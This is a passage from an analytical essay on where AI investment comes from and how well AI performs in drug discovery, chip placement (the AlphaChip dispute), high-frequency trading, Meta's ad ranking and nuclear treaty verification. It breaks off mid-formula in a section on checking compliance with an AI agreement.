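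AI has helped a few companies raise very large venture rounds. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) reports that AI-focused companies made up less than a quarter of venture financings in the first half of 2026 but half of the 14 rounds above $200 million. Their median round, however, was smaller than that of other biotechnology companies.

### Better molecules and better medicines

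No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by November 2026, according to NDTV. Isomorphic Labs had not tested a drug in people or publicly named a candidate. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first aimed to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025. By May 2026 the target was the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). In November he declined to give a new date but said the company would have more to announce in 2027. Isomorphic described its preclinical results as positive in its November funding announcement, but it has not said which molecules produced them.

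Other companies are further along. Insilico Medicine has an AI-discovered drug in a late-stage trial in China. Singh describes a lung-disease drug whose developers used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule. They went from target to candidate in 18 months, compared with three or four years using older methods. In a trial with 71 patients, higher doses brought larger improvements in breathing, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. PYMNTS reports that 45 per cent of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from the second phase of trials, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, but warns that the data are limited.

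Schrödinger's software, which combines physics with machine learning, helped design a psoriasis pill that was awaiting a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration in November 2026. Schrödinger's chief executive says few people heard about the pill because the company didn't call the method AI. If the agency approves it, people will disagree about whether it is the first AI-designed drug, depending on what they count as AI.

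Better molecules may not lead to many more medicines, because most drugs that fail in trials bind to their targets, but the targets turn out not to drive the disease. Wainer quotes Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company Insitro, who compares drugs to keys and proteins to locks. She says AI is getting better at making keys, but researchers often choose the wrong lock. Bruce Booth, an investor at Atlas Venture, counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

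Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, makes a more modest forecast than the technology companies. He thinks AI could cut drug development from twelve years to about eight within a decade, and he hopes it could raise the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from 8 per cent to 12 per cent.

These failures matter less to the order in which AI capabilities arrive, though, than they do to investors. The money pays for better predictions of how molecules behave, which will exist even if the first drugs fail and will be available for other purposes, including harmful ones. Wainer makes a similar point about the genomics boom of the early 2000s, in which many investors lost money but helped produce much better methods for reading genes.

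### Placing components on a chip

Chip makers also need to search a huge number of possible designs, but they can find out in hours or days, instead of years, whether a design is good. One step is *placement*, deciding where each component goes. A section of a chip may contain hundreds of large components called *macros*, mostly blocks of memory, and millions of tiny logic gates. Poor placement leads to long wires, which slow the chip and use more power, or to crowded areas where the wires won't fit.

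Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI method for this task in *Nature* in 2021, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. Google later named it AlphaChip. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns which actions lead to higher scores. AlphaChip places one macro at a time on a grid:

- The *state* is what the program has to work with at each turn: the components, the connections between them, the macros already on the grid and the next macro to place.
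- The *action* is the choice of a grid square for that macro, from those where it would fit.
- The *reward* is zero until the last macro is in place. A faster, conventional method then spreads out the logic gates, and the program receives its score.

The score is

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ (lambda) and γ (gamma) set how much each counts. The minus sign means that shorter wires and less crowding give a higher score.

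To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points and adds its width to its height. If three connected points are at (1,1), (4,2) and (2,5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Moving the third point to (2,3) reduces the estimate to 5.

Engineers ultimately care about the finished chip's speed, power use and size. Design software can estimate these accurately, but far too slowly for a program that needs thousands of attempts, so AlphaChip learns from a simpler score.

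The Google team trained the program on 20 sections of the company's own AI chips, then gave it new ones. The program produced each layout in under six hours, while engineers could take months over the same work. The team reported that on five test sections, the program's layouts matched or beat those of Google's engineers on all the main measures, including power, speed and area.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

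Google's test chips were confidential, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, instead took the code that Google had released, rebuilt missing parts and ran it on public chip designs. They compared its layouts with those produced by a commercial placement tool from Cadence, by human experts and by *simulated annealing*. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre design.

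Google's method generally did worse than the Cadence tool and simulated annealing. The San Diego team also found that a better training score did not reliably mean a better finished chip. Google's code used a starting layout from commercial software, which the team said the *Nature* paper had not made clear. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which also sells design software, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the Google team had left out essential data and compared its method with weak alternatives.

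Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They said the San Diego team had never really tested their method:

- It had skipped the training on earlier chips, which is how the method gains experience.
- It had used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many of the processes that collect practice attempts.
- It had stopped training before the program finished improving.
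- It had used designs for older manufacturing methods.

They also said that the starting layout only helped to group the logic gates and made no important difference. The San Diego team answered the first point by noting that Google had written in its own instructions for the code that training from scratch gave results as good as those in the paper.

The critics showed that the public version of AlphaChip, without earlier training, was not a clear advance on existing tools, but not how the full version performs on Google's chips. Google says that in three successive generations of its AI chips, AlphaChip placed 10, 15 and 25 sections, with wires 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 per cent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Outsiders can't check these figures. Google would lose money by putting bad layouts into its own chips, so its growing use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the method is useful,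 though not that it beats the best commercial software. *Nature* reviewed the complaints and let the paper stand, with an addendum in 2024.

Much of the argument about AlphaChip doesn't separate how it compares with human engineers from how it compares with other software. AlphaChip could be better than engineers but worse than an ordinary search program. It would then be superhuman, but a chip maker would have little reason to pay for it.

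### Selling design software

Google released AlphaChip's code for free and earns its return through better chips, while Synopsys and Cadence earn theirs by selling software. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. Chip-design software has many settings, which engineers used to adjust by hand between runs. DSO.ai and Cerebrus use reinforcement learning to adjust them automatically, across many more design steps than placement alone.

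Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai on 100 commercial chip designs. Cadence advertised up to 20 per cent better results on power, speed and area, and up to ten times the productivity. These figures come from the sellers, and Cadence's are best cases. Customers can compare the software with their own engineers, but licences in this industry have traditionally limited what they can publish about its performance.

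Software suppliers keep more of the value in chips than in drugs. In 2024 Synopsys had revenue of about $6.1 billion and Cadence about $4.6 billion, each more than twice Schrödinger's market value in 2026. One reason is that only a few companies sell the full set of programs a modern chip needs, and a mistake the software misses can ruin an expensive production run. These suppliers can therefore charge a high markup and add AI to products their customers already buy.

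Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up, wants to automate much more of the process. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded it after leaving Google, and by January 2026 it had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion. It hopes that AI will design better chips, which will then train better AI. Like Isomorphic's investors, its investors did not wait for independent tests. They invested while researchers still disagreed about whether the founders' best-known method worked better than the alternatives.

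### Which tasks are superhuman

The evidence that AI outperforms the best human experts varies widely from task to task in the two industries:

| Task | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shape of a single protein | AlphaFold 2 beat every other team in a 2020 contest whose organisers kept the answers secret | Superhuman by a published measure |
| Predicting how a molecule fits a protein and how strongly it binds | Isomorphic's own tests of IsoDDE against other software | Ahead of other software by the company's account; no comparison with chemists |
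| Designing a medicine that works in patients | Early trials by other companies; none by Isomorphic | Only claimed |
| Placing macros on a chip | Google's comparisons with its own engineers, on confidential designs | Superhuman by a published measure, but disputed |
| Adjusting the settings of chip-design software | Figures from Synopsys, Cadence and their customers | Only claimed |
| Designing a whole chip | Ricursive's stated aim | Not yet shown |

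The lack of a human comparison matters less for binding than for the other unproven tasks, because no chemist can work out the positions of thousands of atoms by eye. The useful comparison is with a laboratory experiment. But for medicines and whole chips, human teams already do the entire job, and the AI systems have so far taken over only parts of it.

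## Trading and advertising: paid for by better predictions

A trading firm that predicts a rise in a share price buys the share, and within seconds or days it has made or lost money. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, learns almost as quickly whether somebody clicked on the advertisement it chose. A drug designer may wait ten years to learn whether a molecule was worth the money. In both trading and advertising, the company that builds the prediction system also uses it, so it doesn't have to find customers for the software. It also doesn't need a patent, which would require it to publish its methods.

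### From a forecast to a profit

Most exchanges keep an *order book*, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. A forecasting model takes in every change to that list, along with the prices of related assets, and estimates what a price will be a moment, an hour or a day later. For instance, if many buyers are waiting at $50.00 and few people are selling at $50.01, the price is more likely to rise than fall. The stream of buy and sell orders, or *order flow*, can therefore help predict prices.

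Nobody has to label the training examples for a trading model, because the later price is the right answer. In *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, a 2025 conference talk for the New York firm Hudson River Trading, Khoury described models that process terabytes of market data every day. Their training data are equivalent to trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models learn from. The task is still hard, because markets change, other traders work against the model, and a correct forecast is useless if it comes too late. Market data are also expensive. Fortune (2026) put worldwide spending on them at $49.2 billion in 2025.

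A trading model can be very profitable even if it is wrong almost half the time. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) quotes Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time and that this was enough to make billions. The chief executive of Virtu, another trading firm, said that 51 to 52 per cent of its trades made money.

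Suppose a firm is right 50.75 per cent of the time, and each trade wins or loses $10. Out of 10,000 trades it wins 5,075 and loses 4,925, so it gains $1,500, or 15 cents a trade. If fees and other costs take 10 cents, the firm keeps 5 cents a trade. At a million trades a day, that comes to $50,000 a day, or $12.5 million over 250 trading days. A model that was right 51 per cent of the time, a quarter of a percentage point more, would raise the gain before costs to 20 cents a trade and double the yearly profit to $25 million.

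The number of trades matters as much as the edge. A firm that made only 100 of these trades a day would lose money on about four days in ten, even before costs. With a million trades a day, the luck would nearly cancel out if the trades were independent. Real trades aren't independent, because a firm with one wrong view of the market can lose money on thousands of them at once.

Actual margins are tiny too. XTX Markets, a London firm that uses machine learning to forecast prices, says it trades $250 billion a day. Its three main UK companies had net revenue of £3.93 billion (about $5.2 billion) in 2025. If those companies account for all of its trading, XTX earned roughly $8 on every $100,000 it traded.

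### Computing and profits at three firms

XTX has about 300 employees and more than 25,000 graphics processors for research. The free drug-discovery model that came close to Isomorphic's was trained mostly on 400 processors. According to Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, XTX is spending €1 billion on data centres in Finland. City AM's *Alex Gerko's XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* reports that the firm's profit rose by a third to £1.7 billion that year.

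Hudson River Trading is growing even faster. Its trading revenue was $12.3 billion in 2025, according to *Lambda wins cloud deal with Hudson River Trading* (Nellis, 2026). Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026) gives revenue of $6.4 billion and a profit of about $4.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, revenue was $11.4 billion and net profit was $7.4 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. The firm's revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly one and a half times its revenue for all of 2025.

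Some of this money goes into computing. In May 2026, Hudson River agreed to rent more than 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell systems from the cloud company Lambda. In August, it signed a multi-year deal for newer Nvidia machines. CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) values the deal at several billion dollars. A trading firm with profits like these can fund its next model with earnings from the last one, whereas Isomorphic needed outside investors to pay for its research.

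Jane Street, also based in New York, is the largest of the three. It had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). *Jane Street's AI Evolution* (Miller, 2026) describes a data centre in Texas with 4,032 graphics processors and an internal auction for time on them. Such an auction makes the firm's researchers decide how much extra computing is worth to them.

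Jane Street's revenue is a poor guide to the quality of its forecasts because it includes gains and losses on long-term investments. Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that stakes in private companies and funds added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, most of it from the AI company Anthropic. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes part of the July 2026 loss to the firm's stake in an AI-focused hedge fund and to mistaken bets on Asian shares. Even so, Jane Street had made more than $40 billion in trading revenue that year by mid-August, and one of its partners told staff that short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever".

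### What secrecy hides

Nobody outside these firms can test their models. A drug-design company may hide its method but publish scores on a public test set to convince partners and investors that its product works. A trading firm has no such reason to publish, and a rival who learned which patterns its model uses could trade on them until the profit disappeared. One XTX company, with 127 staff, lists its main activity as protecting and improving the group's intellectual property, according to eFinancialCareers' *Pay at XTX Markets rose modestly for most employees* (2026).

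Most firms of this kind do not disclose their earnings, as Global Trading's *XTX Markets' profits skyrocket in 2024* (2025) notes, so many of the figures above come from unnamed people who have seen the accounts. US rules make large investors list certain holdings every quarter, but these lists reveal little about a trading firm, as Chittum (2026) explains in *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal*. Jane Street's list included $5.44 billion of Nvidia shares at the end of September 2026, but it left out short positions (sales of borrowed shares, which profit if the price falls), purchase dates and any profit or loss.

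Revenue also rises when markets are turbulent, because people trade more and prices move further. Wars and swings in AI shares made 2026 unusually turbulent, so Hudson River's record quarters could reflect better models, faster connections, more capital or a good year for trading. These firms clearly expect more computing to be profitable, since they are spending their own money on it, but how much more accurate their predictions have become as a result is unknown.

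### Private gain and social value

The drug and chip industries make money from products their customers can use, but a trading profit may merely move money from one person to another. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) worked out what this implies for *foreknowledge*, which is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually learn.

Suppose a sack of grain costs $10 today. It will be worth $15 next month if there is a drought and $5 if there isn't, and most people think the two equally likely. A trader who knows the drought is coming buys 100 sacks and makes $500. The people who sold them miss out on the same $500, and there is no more grain than before. The trader would pay up to $500 for the forecast. But if everyone heard it at the same time, the price would jump to $15 at once and nobody could profit from it. Hirshleifer concluded that, under these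 conditions, the community as a whole should pay nothing for the forecast.

Competition makes the waste worse. If two equally good firms race to produce the forecast first, each has an even chance of winning the $500, so each could reasonably spend up to $250 on the race. If both did, they would use up real resources worth the entire prize just to decide which of them gets it.

Hirshleifer also saw that an inventor without an effective patent can still profit from foreknowledge. Eli Whitney had great trouble enforcing his patent on the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton. He could instead have speculated in cotton or cotton-growing land before other people understood how the machine would affect prices.

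The result holds only if people can do nothing with the news but trade on it. If farmers hear about the drought in time to plant a hardier crop, the forecast leads to more food. Share prices can be useful in a similar way, because they help investors and managers decide which companies should expand. Correcting a share price a month sooner might change whether a company builds a factory, but correcting it a few millionths of a second sooner will not.

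Aquilina and colleagues measured the second kind of contest. When a price changes in one market, related prices elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach them profits at the expense of whoever posted them. Ordinary market data contain only the winner's trade. The researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of every message for the shares of 350 large companies, which also show the failed attempts. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* gives the sample size as 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

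They found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, for a prize of about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The races made up 22 per cent of the trading in those 100 shares, and at £2 a race the prizes come to about £27 million a year on this one exchange.

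Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races to trade first were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Other investors pay for this, since traders who expect to lose races offer everyone slightly worse prices. Exchanges could remove the advantage of being slightly faster by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together. The researchers estimated that this would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

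These figures don't show that all automated trading is wasteful. Aquilina and colleagues also credit the move from human trading floors to electronic markets with large reductions in trading costs. The $5 billion is small compared with Jane Street's revenue alone, although it leaves out bonds, currencies and other markets, and the data are more than a decade old. The races reward fast reactions to public news, whereas firms mostly use the big computing clusters to find patterns that others have missed. According to Sen (2026), a Reuters reporter, Jane Street's results in early 2026 owed much to positions it held for several minutes to several days.

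Economists can't yet say how far the private gain from those slower forecasts exceeds their social value. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that people have proposed both subsidies for gathering information and taxes on trading, but that the effects of these policies on general welfare remain largely unexplored. A trading firm, however, will pay for any forecast that earns more than it costs, even if the profit is somebody else's loss. In Acemoglu's model, losses to other traders would count as harm to outsiders, so the market puts too many scientists into the field.

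### How Meta chooses an advertisement

When somebody opens Instagram, advertisers compete for the space on the screen, and software runs an auction before the page loads. Many of them offer to pay for an action, such as a purchase, rather than for being seen. To compare their offers, the system estimates how likely this particular person is to respond to each advertisement:

expected value = bid × predicted chance of a response

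Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a purchase and the system predicts that a user has a 5 in 10,000 chance of buying, so showing the advertisement is worth 1 cent on average. A hotel bids $100 for a booking, but the predicted chance is only 0.8 in 10,000, so its advertisement is worth 0.8 cents and the shoe shop wins. (Meta's auction also takes account of the quality of the advertisement.) If the true chance of selling the shoes was only 3 in 10,000, the shop's advertisement was worth 0.6 cents, and the system should have chosen the hotel. The mistake cost 0.2 cents, but Meta's apps have 3.64 billion users a day, and the system makes this kind of choice every time it fills an advertising space.

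Meta can't run a detailed prediction for every advertisement in the fraction of a second available, so it works in stages. Andromeda, announced in December 2024, quickly narrows tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand plausible ones, which slower, more accurate models then rank. Meta reported that Andromeda improved *recall*, the share of worthwhile advertisements that survive the first cut, by 6 per cent.

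Meta (2025) describes its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, as its most advanced advertising model, and uses it partly to train its other advertising models. By August 2026, Meta was training GEM on several thousand of the latest graphics processors, with four times as much computation as a year earlier, according to *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (Meta, 2026). Part of that increase came from Meta's engineers doubling how efficiently the training used the chips.

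Meta's own results look modest:

| System | When | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Second quarter of 2025 | About 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook's main feed |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, which brings models of up to about a trillion parameters into live ranking | Since late 2025 | 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate among the Instagram users it covered |
| New models of each user's past behaviour, with other improvements | Total reported in August 2026 | 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook, 3.5% more clicks on Facebook |

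A *conversion* is an action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase. The first row comes from BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta's ads foundation model that boosts conversions*, the second from Meta (2026) and the third from Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). The gains probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the progress. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because only Meta has the users and the data.

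### What one per cent is worth

EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) puts Meta's advertising revenue at $63.06 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If 1 per cent more conversions brought in 1 per cent more revenue, Meta would gain about $630 million a quarter, or $2.5 billion a year, which is more than the market value of the drug-design software company Schrödinger.

Revenue follows conversions less closely than this calculation assumes. An advertiser who pays for each purchase pays more as soon as purchases rise, but one with a fixed monthly budget gets more customers for the same money and may raise the budget later. Meta (2026) reported that it showed 10 per cent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each. Better predictions could explain some of the higher price, but so could a general rise in advertiser demand.

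Meta can judge an investment in prediction far more easily than a drug company. It says its advertising models now improve predictably as they grow, as language models do. If that is right, Meta can estimate what a larger model would earn before paying to train it. Isomorphic's investors also believe in scaling laws, but they have to guess whether better predictions will become medicines that people buy.

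Advertisers' demand for one narrow kind of prediction is helping to fund general-purpose AI as well as better advertising. Meta, which gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising, spent $34.9 billion on equipment, buildings and other long-term investments in the third quarter of 2026, when it also launched its first frontier model, Muse Wonder.

The number of conversions is also a poor measure of the benefit to society. Meta earns money when an advertisement introduces someone to a useful product they would never have found, which is a real gain. It also earns money when an advertisement persuades someone to buy shoes from one shop instead of another, although the second shop then loses the sale that the first one gains.

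### Faster than any person

Both kinds of system easily beat people when speed is part of the task. Human reactions take about a fifth of a second, which is at least 20,000 times the typical winning margin in the London races. Meta would need more than seven million people working eight-hour days to choose one advertisement a day for each of its users, at a minute per choice.

But trading programs beat traders on speed, as a calculator beats an accountant at sums. AlphaGo chose better moves than Go players who had plenty of time to think. A harder test of a prediction system would give human experts the same information and as much time as they wanted, then compare their forecasts with the system's. Meta's reported gains don't show how its models would do on such a test, because they measure improvement over what the company used before.

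In trading, people and machines compete in the same markets when positions last for days, so their profits over many years could be used to compare them. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because a firm like Jane Street also has more capital, better data and lower costs than most human traders, and its published revenue includes bets that its own staff chose.

The strongest evidence that machines do these jobs better is that they have largely taken them over. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still handled most financial transactions, and now computers do. A trading firm must now forecast better than other firms' machines, because the human traders it could once beat have left the market. The prospect of more revenue therefore leads firms to keep improving these systems long after they have passed human speed. The improved abilities may also have harmful uses, from price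 collusion to political persuasion.

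## Diplomacy and treaty verification: few buyers and small budgets

Treaty inspectors, like trading firms, search large amounts of data for the few events that matter. A trading firm can make money within seconds of finding one. When inspectors confirm that a country is complying with a treaty, its neighbours are safer, but nobody earns a profit that could pay for better software. Governments have to pay instead, mostly through a handful of agencies. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not using civil nuclear programmes to make weapons. It calls these checks *safeguards*.

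### Why so few people pay

The IAEA has 180 member states, but they share one inspectorate. A company that writes software for reviewing footage from nuclear plants therefore has one large customer and a few smaller ones, such as Euratom, which runs the European Union's inspections. With so few other buyers, the IAEA can push the price down, which means a low markup in Acemoglu's model. The IAEA also has no competitors that could buy the software if the agency rejects it.

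Most of the benefit also goes to countries that didn't buy the tool. Suppose a tool would cost €30 million to build and be worth €4 million to each of 20 countries. It would be worth €80 million in total, but no country would build it alone. Eight countries could split the cost, paying €3.75 million and gaining €250,000 each, but each would do better if another country paid in its place.

Governments get around part of this problem by charging every IAEA member a share of the cost. The IAEA put the total bill for safeguards at €172.4 million for 2026, including some capital spending. But members can still pay late or refuse to increase the budget.

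A verification tool is also of little use unless rival countries trust it. A trading firm profits by keeping its model secret, but if an inspectorate kept its software secret, an accused country could dismiss the accusation as a software error or suspect that the software was passing its secrets to an enemy. The developer may have to let hostile governments examine code that a company would normally protect. Examining the code may also show a cheating government which violations the software misses.

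Developers also struggle to get data. Footage from inside nuclear plants is confidential, plants differ from one another, and the everyday pictures used to train image-recognition models rarely include containers of nuclear fuel.

Finally, serious violations are rare, so developers have few real examples to learn from and few chances to prove that a product works. Rarity also makes false alarms a bigger problem. If 1 in 100,000 recorded events is a violation, a million events would include about 10. A program that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other events would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Meta can tolerate many badly chosen advertisements if the average improves, but an inspectorate has to send somebody to look into each alarm.

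### What the agencies spend

According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), nuclear verification gets €171.4 million in 2026, or 39 per cent of the agency's regular operating budget. The agency had proposed a budget that kept up with inflation, but its members agreed only to match the 2025 figure. Another €40.2 million of planned verification work will go unfunded unless donors pay for it.

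| Verification work in 2026 | Funded (€ million) | Unfunded (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and evaluating individual countries | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Supplying and maintaining instruments | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| Developing new instruments | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Analysing information | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Computer systems and security | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Testing samples in laboratories | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Everything else | 32.6 | 13.6 |
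| Total | 171.4 | 40.2 |

The IAEA's budget has no separate line for AI. The agency includes the development of AI methods under information analysis, along with work on satellite images, countries' declarations and public sources. Some AI work may also come under instruments or computer systems, so the budget doesn't show how much the agency spends on AI. Even if the whole information analysis line went to AI, that would be only €14.4 million.

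The budget shows that the agency pays for inspections first. They are almost fully funded, while the whole €5.2 million gap in information analysis is for development, methods and support. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2018) made a similar distinction. The regular budget covered all inspections and travel, and the development of software and measurement techniques was treated separately. A more recent edition invites universities, foundations, charities and companies to help.

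The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. It has a 2026 budget of $139.31 million and just over 300 staff, according to the CTBTO's *The Organization*.

Governments have frozen the budgets of both the IAEA and the CTBTO, even though some of them think this does damage. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union and its members told the IAEA that repeated freezes amount to real cuts and will eventually affect its work. They also complained that late payments had repeatedly left the agency short of cash, but were prepared to support its draft 2027 budget as it stood. The EU has raised a similar concern about the upkeep of the CTBTO's sensors, while also supporting its 2027 budget.

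The trading firm XTX Markets is spending €1 billion on data centres in Finland, nearly six times the IAEA's yearly budget for verification. A single firm that expects a profit can therefore spend far more on computing than nearly all the world's governments together spend on checking the use of nuclear material through the IAEA. But XTX's data centres are a one-off investment that will last for years, while much of the IAEA's yearly budget pays for inspectors, instruments and laboratory work. The agency also wouldn't need to match XTX's spending if, for example, a good verification program cost €3 million to develop.

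### Software that watches the cameras

Reviewing surveillance video is a good example of what this money can buy. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, counted more than 1,300 IAEA cameras in 2021, running day and night. Most of the footage is of no interest to inspectors, who are looking for a few kinds of event, such as a crane lifting a *cask*, a heavy container for used nuclear fuel, out of a storage pool. Used fuel contains plutonium, so a cask that leaves the pool and doesn't reach its declared destination could be the start of a weapons programme.

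The IAEA's older software detects motion by comparing images and flagging those that have changed, so it may flag a passing worker as well as a cask of spent fuel. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) describe a replacement that recognises objects. They built it for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, because inspectors take especially long to review footage of casks moving from pools to dry storage.

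The new system works in four stages:

1. Cameras at the plant send their images to dedicated computers.
2. A neural network that has learned from labelled images looks for casks and for the activities that matter to inspectors.
3. The system marks these events in the IAEA's review software and fills in part of a report.
4. An inspector looks at the marked events and decides what they mean.

Computers can process the images as they arrive, so the results are ready when the inspector sits down. This solved the problem that inspectors might wait a long time for the network to run, which Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) had pointed out in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*.

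The 2021 team also tested how well an early version of the program could find casks. After training on roughly 1,900 images, it scored 92.9 per cent on another 475, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. The score is *mean average precision*, which combines *precision*, the share of the program's detections that are right, and *recall*, the share of real casks that it finds. If the images contain 100 casks and the program marks 95 objects, 90 of them correctly, its precision is about 95 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent. A more cautious setting marks fewer objects, which usually raises precision and lowers recall. Mean average precision summarises the results across all settings, so 92.9 per cent does not mean that the program missed 7.1 per cent of the casks.

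The researchers chose the 475 test images at random. If those images came from the same cameras as the training images, the test was easier than monitoring a new plant would be. It was also probably easier than catching a cheat, who might disguise a cask or block the view. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues reported that their system was far more accurate than motion detection, but their summary gives no error rates.

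The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed a similar tool for Euratom's inspectors, which is now going into use. The Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cuts the number of events needing manual review by 98 per cent without missing anything important.

These figures come from the developer, and the 98 per cent does not measure how often the tool misses something. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 events mattered. If the tool wrongly discarded one of them, the inspector would have 199 events to review instead of 200, and the reduction would still be 98 per cent. To test the claim that the tool misses nothing important, somebody would have to search the discarded footage by hand or stage events for the cameras to record.

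Missing a violation is much worse than raising a false alarm, and notes from an IAEA technical meeting recommend that developers penalise missed events when they train these systems. If a missed event counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should flag an event whenever

100 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the event matters. That works out at p > 1/101, so the program should alert the inspector to anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being important. The inspector then gets more false alarms, so a cautious tool saves less time.

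In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to a workshop on AI. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend a finding about whether a country is complying. The agency must also protect confidential information and work with limited computing resources. At the workshop, small models built for one task looked attractive because they are cheaper and easier to check than large general ones, and they sometimes perform better.

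General-purpose models may still help with the shortage of labelled images. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) used a training exercise for surveillance review to try models that handle both text and images. These models let people search footage by typing what they are looking for. Participants liked this, but their approval is weak evidence of how many objects the models missed.

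We can't tell from these results whether the software is superhuman, because the published scores compare it with labelled images or older software, not with an alert inspector who has plenty of time. But the results do show that a useful verification tool can exist without much of a market. The IAEA developed the early version with Brookhaven and Sandia, two US government laboratories, using types of neural network that researchers had already developed for other purposes.

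### Chatbots for diplomats

Diplomats read, translate and write a lot, and general-purpose models can already help with that. In 2024 the US State Department gave its staff an internal chatbot, StateChat, for translating, summarising and drafting. A foreign ministry can afford such a tool because businesses want the same abilities and have paid for most of the development.

Advice on foreign policy is harder to judge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has used Pentagon money to explore what chatbots could do for diplomacy. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), its researchers and the company Scale AI tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, alliances and cooperation between countries. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation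 significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

Newer models have replaced all the ones CSIS tested, so the rankings are out of date. A more lasting problem is that the scenarios have no correct answers. A model that recommends escalation less often isn't necessarily a better diplomat, since a threat sometimes prevents a war. CSIS measured tendencies that a ministry should know about before it relies on a model, but nobody could use the test to train a superhuman diplomat.

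### Checking an agreement on AI

Governments that wanted to limit AI would need checks that no international agency carries out today. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is a file that somebody can copy, and the same chips can train permitted or forbidden models.

The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how those chips had been used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the model it was training, and the developer would keep detailed records of the whole run. Inspectors could later examine some of the chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. They would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

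Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a share f of the registered chips contains evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

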